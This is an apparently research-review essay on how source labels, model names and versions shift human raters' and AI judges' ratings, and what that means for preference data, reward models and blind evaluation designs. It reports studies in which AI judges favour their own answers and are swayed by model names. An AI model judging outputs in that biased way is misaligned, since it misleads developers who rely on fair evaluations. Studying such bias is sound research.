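Even for accuracy, the label is sometimes fair evidence. Suppose that 90% of a physician's claims on some topic are true and 80% of a chatbot's are. A rater who can't check a claim should trust it ten percentage points less if it comes from the chatbot. Now suppose she looks it up in a reference work that confirms 95% of true claims and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 95/5, or 19:

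physician: 9 to 1 becomes 171 to 1, or 99.4%

chatbot: 4 to 1 becomes 76 to 1, or 98.7%

The justified gap has shrunk from ten points to less than one, so the rater is making a mistake if she still marks the chatbot's claim down by ten points. The invented figures assume that the chatbot is less accurate than the physician. If it were more accurate, the AI label would justify *more* trust by the same reasoning.

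The AI label should still count for a first-hand report such as "This stretch eased my pain within a week", because raters can't look it up as they can a statement like "Adults should not exceed this dose". Raters could therefore look up the checkable statements before rating them, and say separately how far they would rely on the rest. With a single trust score, a developer can't tell sensible doubt about the stretch from needless doubt about the dose.

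### Scoring trust against accuracy

To learn whether AI labels help or hurt people's judgment of which texts to trust, researchers need texts whose accuracy they know. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and couldn't tell them apart. A label that lowered trust in AI answers would have helped people judge the inaccurate ones but misled them about the accurate ones. Participants in *But it sounded confident* did better and often spotted a chatbot's inaccurate advice, but they could miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk.

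Asking people how much they trust a system can't replace this test. *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which users found a medical system more reliable when it adapted its explanations to their emotions, although the same model made the predictions either way. The experiment didn't test whether users made better decisions with the adapted explanations.

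*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports dermatologists' reliance on correct and incorrect AI advice separately, a scoring method other studies could use. Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time, while those whose first answer was right kept it 86% of the time when the AI was wrong.

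Researchers could add labels to this design by showing people correct and incorrect answers, each with a human label, an AI label or no label, and recording which they accept. If the AI label mostly reduces acceptance of incorrect answers, it is a useful warning. But it could also increase acceptance of incorrect answers, as in an experiment where labels raised belief in false social media posts.

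If the label reduces acceptance of all answers equally, its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 AI answers are correct and the label makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept any of them. They would reject eight more correct answers and two more incorrect ones. The label is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. That could be true for drug doses but probably isn't for restaurant tips.

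## Whether a label lowers all scores alike or changes their order

Preference data mostly record which answer raters preferred. If every answer carried an AI label that lowered its score by the same amount, raters would still prefer the same answers. If the label lowers some scores more than others, raters can prefer a different answer, and a model trained on those preferences will learn to write differently.

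To separate these effects, the Bradley–Terry score u of a text can be split into three parts:

u = q(text) + b(label) + c(text, label)

Here q is the text's score when raters see no label, and b is the average change that a label makes across all texts. The last part, c, is the label-by-text interaction, or how much more or less than average the label changes the score of this particular text. The choice between texts A and B then depends on:

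uA − uB = (qA − qB) + (bA − bB) + (cA − cB)

### When the label cancels and when it doesn't

If both texts carry the AI label and c is zero for both, then bA and bB are equal and cancel out. Raters then choose between the texts as they would have without a label, however much they dislike AI.

If the texts carry different labels, b no longer cancels, so it shifts the choice towards the text with the more popular label. The same happens when raters see a different model's name on each answer. A second study by Lim and Schmälzle suggests that even a small shift can change what people choose. They asked 183 adults to pick the best five of the 30 anti-vaping messages from their first study. Their model predicts that people with average attitudes to AI would pick about 2.6 AI messages if the sources were hidden and 2.1 if the messages were labelled correctly (p = 0.023). Yet the labels changed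 this group's average ratings by less than 0.1 points. The messages were close in quality, so a small change in how people rated them could alter which ones made the top five. However, when people in the first study ranked all 30 messages, the labels made no significant difference.

Labelling only some texts can also change the scores of the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research on warning labels in which people found the items without a warning more believable, even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

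If both texts carry the AI label but c differs between them, b cancels and cA − cB remains. The order reverses when this difference helps the weaker text by more than the stronger text's lead.

Here is an invented example. Someone who has just lost her job asks for help. One reply is warm and says "I'm so sorry, I really feel for you", while the other explains how to apply for benefits. The AI label lowers the warm reply's score by 0.5 and the practical reply's by 0.1:

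| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Practical reply | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Predicted share choosing the warm reply | 55% | 45% |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the shares as 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.55 and 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.45. This treats one rating point as one unit of u, a convenient assumption that would need checking with real data. If these were the only two texts, b would be −0.3, and c would be −0.2 for the warm reply and +0.2 for the practical one.

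A reward model trained on the labelled choices would learn to score the practical reply higher, although raters who saw no label preferred the warm one.

### What the crossed experiments leave open

Ruben and colleagues, using medical answers, and Festor and colleagues, using relationship advice, each ran an experiment that crossed actual source with stated source. Neither found a reliable difference between the AI label's effect on AI texts and its effect on human texts, which might seem to show that c is small.

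But these tests compare the average AI text with the average human text, and c can vary a lot within each group. Suppose the AI label lowers every warm text's score by 0.5 and every practical text's score by 0.1, and half the texts from each source are warm. Both sources then lose 0.3 on average, so the experiment finds no interaction, even though the label has changed the order of texts within each group.

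Even if the sources differed in warmth, the test could easily miss the resulting difference in how much they lose. If 70% of the AI texts and 30% of the human ones were warm, the AI texts would lose 0.38 points and the human ones 0.22, a gap of 0.16. A gap of that size appeared in Festor's first experiment, in ratings of how well the writer had detected the friend's emotions, but it missed the study's strict significance threshold (p = 0.034).

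The statistical model in that study also gave each text its own average rating but not its own label effect, so it could not have detected a change in order within a group. A new analysis of the data might still help, because the same 100 texts appeared under each label. Only about ten people rated each text under each label, which is too few to identify the texts that lost the most points, but the analysis could check whether the losses differ widely between texts.

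### A label that helped false posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger interaction in a study of belief in science posts. GPT-4 wrote eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to X. Four gave accurate information about food safety or disease prevention, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. In the spring of 2024, 433 participants rated how credible each post was on a five-point scale. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red warning at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

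In Lin and Zhang's study, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. They had expected the reverse, because they thought the label would make people more careful. Without the label, true posts scored 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, false posts scored 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so readers could no longer tell the two apart.

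Across all eight posts, the label raised credibility by about 0.25 points on average. This average is misleading, because a researcher who ignored accuracy might have concluded from it that AI labels make people slightly more trusting.

The label's effect also varied with people's attitudes to AI. Among people with relatively positive attitudes, labelling the food posts raised belief in false claims by 1.42 points and lowered belief in true posts by 0.19. Among those with relatively negative attitudes, it raised belief in false claims by 0.69 points and lowered belief in true posts by 0.44.

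Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, so the label makes a false claim that looks factual seem more authoritative. They think the label also weakens the impression that a true post comes from a human expert. They didn't test this explanation, and it is unclear why a reputation for objectivity wouldn't help true posts too.

The result may also depend on a few unusual posts. For participants with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of the two false posts about food by 1.05 points, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 for the two false posts about disease. The prompts also asked for fallacies typical of real misinformation in the false posts and a conversational style in the true ones, so the label may have interacted with the posts' style rather than their accuracy. The result held when Lin and Zhang allowed posts to differ in average credibility,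 but eight posts are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of other differences between them.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), a larger study of 4,976 people in the US and UK, found no such reversal. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. In the first of the two experiments, the AI label's effect was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labelling a headline false. Unlabelled true headlines scored 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones on a six-point scale, so the AI label's effect was too small to close that gap.

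The two studies differ in country, label wording and type of text, so both results could be right. Altay and Gilardi's result is better evidence about AI labels in general because it comes from far more people and twice as many items. Lin and Zhang's result is a reason to check for large interactions before assuming that a label affects every text equally.

A label can also lower the score of a weak text more than that of a strong one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang of messages correcting health misinformation. The label "AI-written" made the messages less persuasive, but strong arguments offset part of the loss. If the same happened when raters compared two answers that both carried the AI label, they would choose the well-argued answer over the poorly argued one more often than they would without the label.

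### Warmth and claimed feelings

In the invented example, the label's effect depends on the reply's tone, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The closest match comes from Rubin and colleagues, who found that the AI label lowered ratings of replies that shared feelings or offered care, but hardly affected those that only showed understanding. However, their participants rated one reply each and never chose between two.

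The label's effect clearly depended on the message in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In its second study, 280 people each read a message from a fictional acquaintance called John, with or without a note about AI help, and rated how warm he seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Message | No note | AI note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
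| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The drops for apologies and thanks were significant, but the small rises for brags and blames were not. This fits the researchers' view that the note weakens evidence of both good and bad character. John still seemed warmer when he apologised than when he blamed, but the gap fell from 1.75 points to 0.53. If choices between texts followed the same pattern, they would move closer to 50–50 but not reverse.

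The same people also rated John's competence. The note lowered this rating by 0.61 points, with no clear difference between the messages (p = 0.15). So c can be large for one question about a text and close to zero for another. However, these are ratings of John, and a chatbot's answer has no human sender to rate.

Customer service is closer to that situation. In three laboratory experiments, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), *Bots with Feelings*, found that expressing positive emotion did less to improve customers' ratings of the service when the agent was an AI than when it was a human employee. Yin's explanation, in McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, is that "people do not expect chatbots to have feelings". The experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, before millions of people began confiding in chatbots, so those expectations may have changed.

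More recent research suggests many people still hold these beliefs. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought a chatbot could not share feelings or care. About two-thirds of the participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which apologies people prefer from chatbots, stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions.

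We can't infer from beliefs like these which answer people would choose. One participant in the empathy study said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real, which makes it more comforting. That person might well prefer the warm reply while knowing that nobody felt anything.

In the most direct test of tone, there was no sign that the label affected humorous and sombre messages differently (p = 0.50). Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, used ChatGPT to write 500-word messages of both kinds about lesser-known harms of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. About 385 smokers each read one message, credited either to AI or to a group of experts and creative writers. They rated the human group more credible as a source, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.49 for AI, but the label made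 no clear difference to how effective they found the messages.

With fewer than 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that last comparison is about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment could have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points between the label's effects on the two tones. Neither tone required the writer to claim any feelings, so the result is weak evidence about how people would rate a chatbot that tells someone it is sorry.

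König and colleagues found what looks like a change in order. Of their three nutrition texts, all by ChatGPT, the one about diets was the most trusted without a note about AI (5.48 out of 7) and the least trusted with one (5.01). Trust in the snacks text went from 5.26 to 5.31, and trust in the supplements text from 5.40 to 5.31. The interaction between note and text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the researchers tested five different ratings, so one result this close to the threshold wouldn't be surprising by chance. But most readers didn't notice the note, which would have made any real effect look much smaller.

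### What annotators know about the author

In ordinary annotation, AI models write all the answers and raters usually know it. According to the partial instructions included in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters had to judge whether several "outputs" were helpful, truthful and harmless, and whether each would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Anthropic's crowdworkers that year held conversations with an AI assistant and picked the better of two replies at each turn, so they almost certainly knew they were judging an AI. DeepMind's raters for Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, also checked whether it had broken specific rules, including one against claiming to have feelings. Instructions may have changed since then.

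Because every answer has the same stated source, b cancels. It may be small in any case, as it was in the Airbnb experiment when people didn't expect a mix of human and AI profiles. But c doesn't cancel, and it can't be separated from q using ordinary preference data, because every record comes from a rater who knew that AI wrote both answers. The reward model therefore learns q + c as a single number, and more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of that number more precise.

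This isn't necessarily a problem. People who ask a chatbot for comfort also know it is a chatbot. If they find "I really feel for you" hollow for that reason, raters who react the same way are giving the developer the right information. If the instructions forbid claims of feeling, as Sparrow's did, a lower score for the warm reply is what the developer asked for.

An AI label can mislead raters when people ask a chatbot for text to send under their own name. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is an empty claim from a chatbot, but it can be sincere on a card that a colleague signs. A rater who marks down the draft because an AI wrote it could teach the model to write colder cards. Developers could reduce this risk by telling raters who will send the text and who will read it.

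Ratings may also depend on what raters think the AI did. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi explained the label "AI-generated" in different ways. The label lowered ratings when participants got no explanation or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they were told that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Raters might therefore judge a card differently if they see it as the colleague's own message, drafted with help, than if they see it as a chatbot's.

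### Judging the same pairs under each label

To measure c directly, researchers would need people to judge the same pairs of answers under different labels. The two answers in each pair, both written by AI, could differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the writer claims a feeling. One random group of raters would be told that AI wrote both answers, another that a person wrote both, and a third would see no label. Since both answers in a pair would carry the same label, b would cancel, and any reliable difference between the groups' choices would come from c.

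The change can be measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share choosing the warm reply. In the invented example, the log-odds fall from ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2 without a label to −0.2 with the AI label. This drop of 0.4 is how much more the label lowers the warm reply's score than the other reply's (0.5 − 0.1).

For a single pair, researchers would need about 390 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 55% to 45%. But results from one pair can't be generalized to all warm answers, as Lin and Zhang's eight posts illustrate. A better design would use 200 pairs, with 20 raters per label for each pair. The resulting 4,000 choices under each label would be enough to detect an average shift of about four percentage points if the choices are mostly independent.

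The analysis should let the label's effect vary from pair to pair. Otherwise, if the label helps the warm answer in some pairs and hurts it in others, the effects could cancel out and leave an average shift near zero. As in other label experiments, researchers should also ask all three groups afterwards who they think wrote the answers.

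## Whether naming the model changes ratings

When raters know that AI wrote both of the answers they are comparing, the label "AI" applies equally to both, but the models' names can still sway their ratings. A rater who sees that one answer came from GPT-5 and the other from GPT-3.5 will probably expect the first to be better before reading either. A *name effect* is a label effect produced by a model's name, maker or version.

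The average label effect b for a named model can be split into two parts:

b(name) = b(AI) + r(name)

Here r is the effect on a rating of naming the model, beyond the effect of the plain label "AI". When raters compare two named models, the names shift the comparison only by the difference between their r values. Most research on disclosure used plain AI labels or compared an AI with a person, so it provides little evidence about r.

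### What a name adds to the label "AI"

A version number suggests how capable a model is. A maker's name reminds raters of the company's reputation, its country and how it handles data. Raters who have used a model for months also have their own memories of it, which the word "AI" wouldn't bring to mind.

Some of these associations are sensible reasons for choosing where to type something private, but they don't help a rater judge which of two finished answers is better. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a graduate student in China who uses the Chinese model DeepSeek because she fears that ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But when she wants to complain about her university, she trusts ChatGPT more because the Chinese government won't find out.

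Researchers have mostly studied name effects in AI judges, models that rate other models' answers. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested AI judges for six biases, including a reaction to real model names. They tested people for four of the six but left out names because, they said without giving evidence, people "are not likely to be impacted by the anonymity of model names".

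Another of their results gives some reason to doubt it. They showed people pairs of answers with an invented note that 85% of people preferred one of them, then showed each pair again with the note moved to the other answer. In 47% of pairs, people chose the answer with the note both times, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing. Part of this effect came from simply mentioning an answer, since an irrelevant note about a system liking apples and oranges produced 35%. Still, if a claim about what most people prefer can sway raters, a well-known model's name might too.

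Nobody appears to have published the simplest test, which would show people the same answer under the names of rival models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and compare the ratings. The closest result comes from Landrum and colleagues' health-advice experiment, where ChatGPT and the unnamed "AI nurse" got nearly the same ratings. The best-known name in AI therefore added little there, although the word "nurse" may have raised the unnamed AI's ratings.

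### Old and new versions

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, varied only whether a product seemed to be the newer version. They asked 48 people to compare two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in a label, "old" or "new", and in cosmetic details such as colour and font. They rotated the labels, colours and order so that a popular colour couldn't explain the results.

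Up to 77% of participants (about 37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new", far more than chance would produce. This is the highest figure across the products, so the figure for chatbots may be lower.

Participants rated the chatbot version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the labels, because the preferred version could have either label, and people would normally rate it higher even if the labels had no influence. The search engines provide better evidence that a label can change ratings, since they scored up to 7.1% higher when labelled "new".

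Participants may also have guessed that the researchers had built the "new" version and wanted it to win. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which people favoured whichever of two identical products they thought the researcher had made. An annotator who thinks a developer is testing its latest model could react the same way.

### Overselling and underselling a model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues used real version names. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each participant saw a page that introduced the model, truthfully or not, as the weakest, middle or strongest of its family. For example, a participant using GPT-3.5 might be told it was GPT-5.

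Participants rated the model after reading the page but before using it:

| How the page described the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| As a stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurately | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| As a weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Ratings in the oversold and undersold groups differed by d = 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Compared with an accurate description, underselling lowered the intelligence rating by d = 0.53, while overselling raised it by only 0.12.

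Participants gave these first ratings before seeing any of the model's work, so the ratings show only that they believed the page. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases for sets of initials. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They tested the initial gap and the changes during the session but did not test the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain.

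The groups also used different models. Because the strongest model in a family can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, the page's influence was probably larger than the remaining gap.

This imbalance makes the results on prompting harder to interpret. In the initials task, oversold participants sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and gave more direct orders, while undersold participants wrote longer messages and worked with the model more collaboratively. The oversold group's final phrases were also about twice as similar to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the page. But the oversold group mostly had weaker models, and people also send short orders when a model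 keeps giving them bad jokes.

GPT-5 scored the quality of each finished piece, and each step up in the real model's strength raised the score by about 0.44 standard deviations. Each step from underselling to overselling the model raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error on the 0.14 is roughly 0.25 either way, so underselling or overselling could still have had a modest effect.

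The evidence does not fully support the suggestion in the paper's title that people rate a model's description instead of its work. Changes in participants' ratings were closely linked to whether they felt the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all to the scores for their work. But those scores were noisy enough that they could hide a real link. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the human raters had with one another. Whether a model meets someone's expectations also depends partly on how good its answers are.

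The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the model's name, because the page listed the model's release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity beside the name, and participants may have reacted to those. It never swapped one family's name for the other's, so it can't show whether people rate the same answer differently when they think it came from OpenAI or from Anthropic.

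### A model's country

Experiments on a model's country of origin are also scarce. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, compared AI fact-checkers from the United States and China, but they studied how credible people found the fact-checker and the news it had flagged, not how people rated a chatbot's answers.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came closer to testing the effect of naming a model. They introduced 403 American adults to a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants debated the chatbot for three rounds about government surveillance or social media, and it always argued against their opinion.

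Before the debate, participants who expected a Chinese model rated it lower than the American model on integrity and on caring about its users (d = 0.26), but the same on competence. This fits the remarks of the Chinese student, who called a foreign company's model powerful but questioned what the company might do with her data.

The country made no significant difference after the debate. On average, participants moved about ten points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and the movement was similar for both names. Objectivity was the only quality of the model that they rated after reading its arguments, and they rated the two chatbots about equally objective.

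A small effect is still possible. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences in persuasion larger than d = 0.28, which is larger than the average creative-writing penalty. For objectivity, they narrowly failed to rule out a difference of that size. Each participant also used only one chatbot, and a model's country of origin might matter more when an American and a Chinese model appear side by side.

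Because both names were invented, the experiment isolates the effect of the country well but can't show how people would react to DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they may have used or read about for years.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o without their names

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and robotic compared with GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a day later. Some of these users may have disliked GPT-5's answers, while others may have resented losing a model they were attached to. Two blind tests seemed to offer a way to tell these reasons apart.

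An anonymous developer built a website that showed visitors pairs of answers without the models' names and then told them which model they had chosen more often. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5. There was no total count, and people may have been more likely to post results that surprised or pleased them.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, ran a more careful test. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote their own prompts on topics such as sensitive life advice and venting, and compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied.

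Surge AI describes evaluators' preference for GPT-4o as slight in one part of its write-up and clear in another. "Slight" is more accurate, because evaluators chose GPT-4o in about 53% of roughly 770 choices, excluding ties. If those choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 56%, so the lead could be due to chance.

The two tests don't necessarily conflict. Surge AI asked only for personal topics, where GPT-4o's warmth should help it most, while the website's prompts ranged from creative writing to technical problems. The website's developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise visitors could easily tell them apart. That probably removed some of the chattiness that GPT-4o's fans liked.

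Neither test measured a name effect, because nobody in either test saw the names while choosing. The effect of showing the names is:

name effect = share choosing GPT-4o with names shown − share choosing GPT-4o with names hidden

Both tests estimated only the share of choices a model receives when names are hidden, so they can't show whether naming it changes that share. In Surge AI's blind test, 53% of evaluators' choices went to GPT-4o. If another random group had seen the names, a 60% share would have meant that the names helped GPT-4o by about seven points, and a 45% share that they hurt it by about eight.

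The public complaints about GPT-5 can't stand in for the missing group or show that people disliked the model only because they knew what it was. The people who complained weren't a random sample of users. Many were judging long relationships with a chatbot instead of single answers, and some were angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice. Any of these could explain a difference between their opinions and the results of a blind test.

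A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same pairs with the model names hidden, correct or swapped, as Haverals and Martin did with human and AI labels. Detecting a shift from 53% to 48% would take about 1,600 choices in each group, twice as many as Surge AI collected.

### AI judges that see names

The effect of naming a model is much easier to study in AI judges than in human raters, because a researcher can quickly have an AI rate the same text under many names. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write one blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then chose the best post on each topic, with the posts labeled with no model names, the correct names or swapped names.

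False names shifted the judges' choices by up to 50 percentage points. Posts generally did better when labeled "Claude" and worse when labeled "Gemini", even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled "Gemini" and 51% when they were labeled "Claude". Ratings of specific qualities moved by at most 12 points, with informativeness changing most and conciseness hardly at all. The test covered only ten topics, so the exact figures might be quite different for other texts.

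Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, seem to have found that models favored their own answers slightly less when names were shown. Eight models answered doctors' questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. With names hidden, a judge placed its own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. With true names shown on the same 200 questions, the difference was 1.15 positions.

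The names could still have had a substantial effect on the rankings, because the measure only compares a model's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' ranking of that answer. If the name "Claude" made every judge move Claude's answer up by one position, both rankings would rise together and the measure wouldn't change. The study could therefore miss the effect of a reputation that all the judges share, which is the kind of effect Saraf and colleagues found.

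Names can also change an AI judge's behaviour without helping any particular model. In the 2023 tests by Koo and colleagues, real model names seem to have made GPT-4 less consistent. It chose whichever answer was listed first, even when the order was swapped, for 46% of pairs when the models had real names and 17% when they had made-up ones.

Results from AI judges can't replace data from people. An AI judge's associations with a model's name come from its training, while a person's may come from using the model, reading the news or worrying about who will see their data. AI judges also prefer their own answers, a bias that has no counterpart in people.

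Even for plain human and AI labels, studies differ on how AI judges compare with people. *Label Effects* (2026) found that the two behaved similarly, with people relying heavily on the labels and AI judges paying more attention to the label than to the text. In Haverals and Martin's study of literary style, labels affected AI judges more than people. They affected AI judges less than people in *Label Over Logic?*, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same arguments as the human participants. Since the comparison can go either way for a simple label, we can't use a 50-point shift among AI judges to estimate how far a model's name would move a human rater.

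## Whether raters can be kept blind, and how to design for it

Raters who see no label can still guess who wrote a text. If their guess affects their scores, blind ratings can contain some of the same bias as labelled ones.

### Suspicion without a label

Some readers now accuse books of being AI-written without being asked who wrote them. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used an AI model to find reviews whose writers suspected AI authorship. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), two of them wrongly. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

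Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being written by AI. One wrote that the book "read like copied from ChatGPT". These readers can't have detected AI text, and probably meant that the writing was formulaic. The flagged reviews also complained more about shallow content than other critical reviews did (d = 0.90). Suspicion may have caused these readers' low opinion of a book or resulted from it.

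Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, linked such beliefs to behaviour, using news photos instead of text. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photo or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line naming its source. Participants chose whether to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated. Of those who saw the real photo without a source line, 47.2% said it was AI-generated. The figure was only 51.6% among those who saw the AI image with a line stating that AI had made it.

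The image and the source line made little difference to sign-ups, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3%. But demand for the newsletter and perceived quality of the outlet were both about ten percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-made, even when it was real.

Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. However, they didn't randomise what people believed, and they asked about it after the sign-up decision, so someone who disliked the article may have been quicker to call its photo fake. To address this, they ran a further analysis that used only the extra belief in AI use that the randomly assigned label had produced. It supported an effect of belief on the outlet's perceived quality, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

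In other settings, people hardly seem to consider AI unless something prompts them. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and give their impression of the sender. Participants who were told that AI had generated the message thought much worse of the sender. Those told nothing had almost the same impression as those told that the sender had written it, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

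Zhu and Molnar told a further group that AI might have written the message. Their model predicts this group's impression as a weighted average:

impression when unsure = p × impression if AI + (1 − p) × impression if human

Here p is the probability, in the reader's judgment, that AI wrote the message. A reader who thinks the chances are even should end up halfway between the two impressions. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, this group's impressions were much closer to those of people who believed a human wrote the message, so mentioning AI did not make them very suspicious. People who rate chatbot answers for a living have more reason to think about the source, so this result may not apply to them.

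### Recognising AI, and which AI

Most people are bad at guessing whether a text is by AI. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. No model stood out as easier to spot. University lecturers did slightly better in a study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

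People who often write with AI can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had five such people classify 300 articles, half of them by AI. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. In the first batch, these five correctly identified 92.7% of the AI articles on average and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. Four people with little or no experience of writing with AI identified 56.7% and mislabeled about 52%, but were confident in their answers.

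The sample was only five hand-picked people, and the articles came from 2024 models. But an annotator who reads chatbot answers all day is probably more like these five than like the general public.

Telling one model from another seems to be harder for people. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program that could tell which of five models had written a text 97.1% of the time. The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time with two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

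Current AI models can identify which company's model wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges one text at a time, with no list of possible authors. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The judges associated GPT with hedged claims and one-line paragraphs, Claude with quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stock clichés and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Removing names therefore does little to blind an AI judge to these three companies. Desai and colleagues didn't test whether people can learn to recognise the same habits.

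A rater can also recognise a style but attribute it to the wrong model. The three best judges in that study attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A person who made the same mistake might rate Kimi's texts higher because of Claude's reputation.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) found a similar error with code. GPT-5.3-Codex was shown pairs of code samples, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and correctly picked out Claude's only 7.8% of the time. A simple rule based on whether the code included a built-in description would have been right 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have detected a real difference but attributed it to the wrong model.

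### What gives a source away, and what masking costs

A chatbot sometimes gives its own name or its maker's. Otherwise, raters have to guess the source from stock phrases, formatting, length and, in live conversations, response time. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study most often mentioned words that AI overuses, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and formulaic structure came second. One of Dibia's reviewers pointed to "em dashes and three point sentences".

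Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how much of this evidence can be removed. They trained a program to tell which of eight models had written an answer, then disguised the answers in several ways:

| Version of the answer | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| Paraphrased by an AI model | 71.9% |
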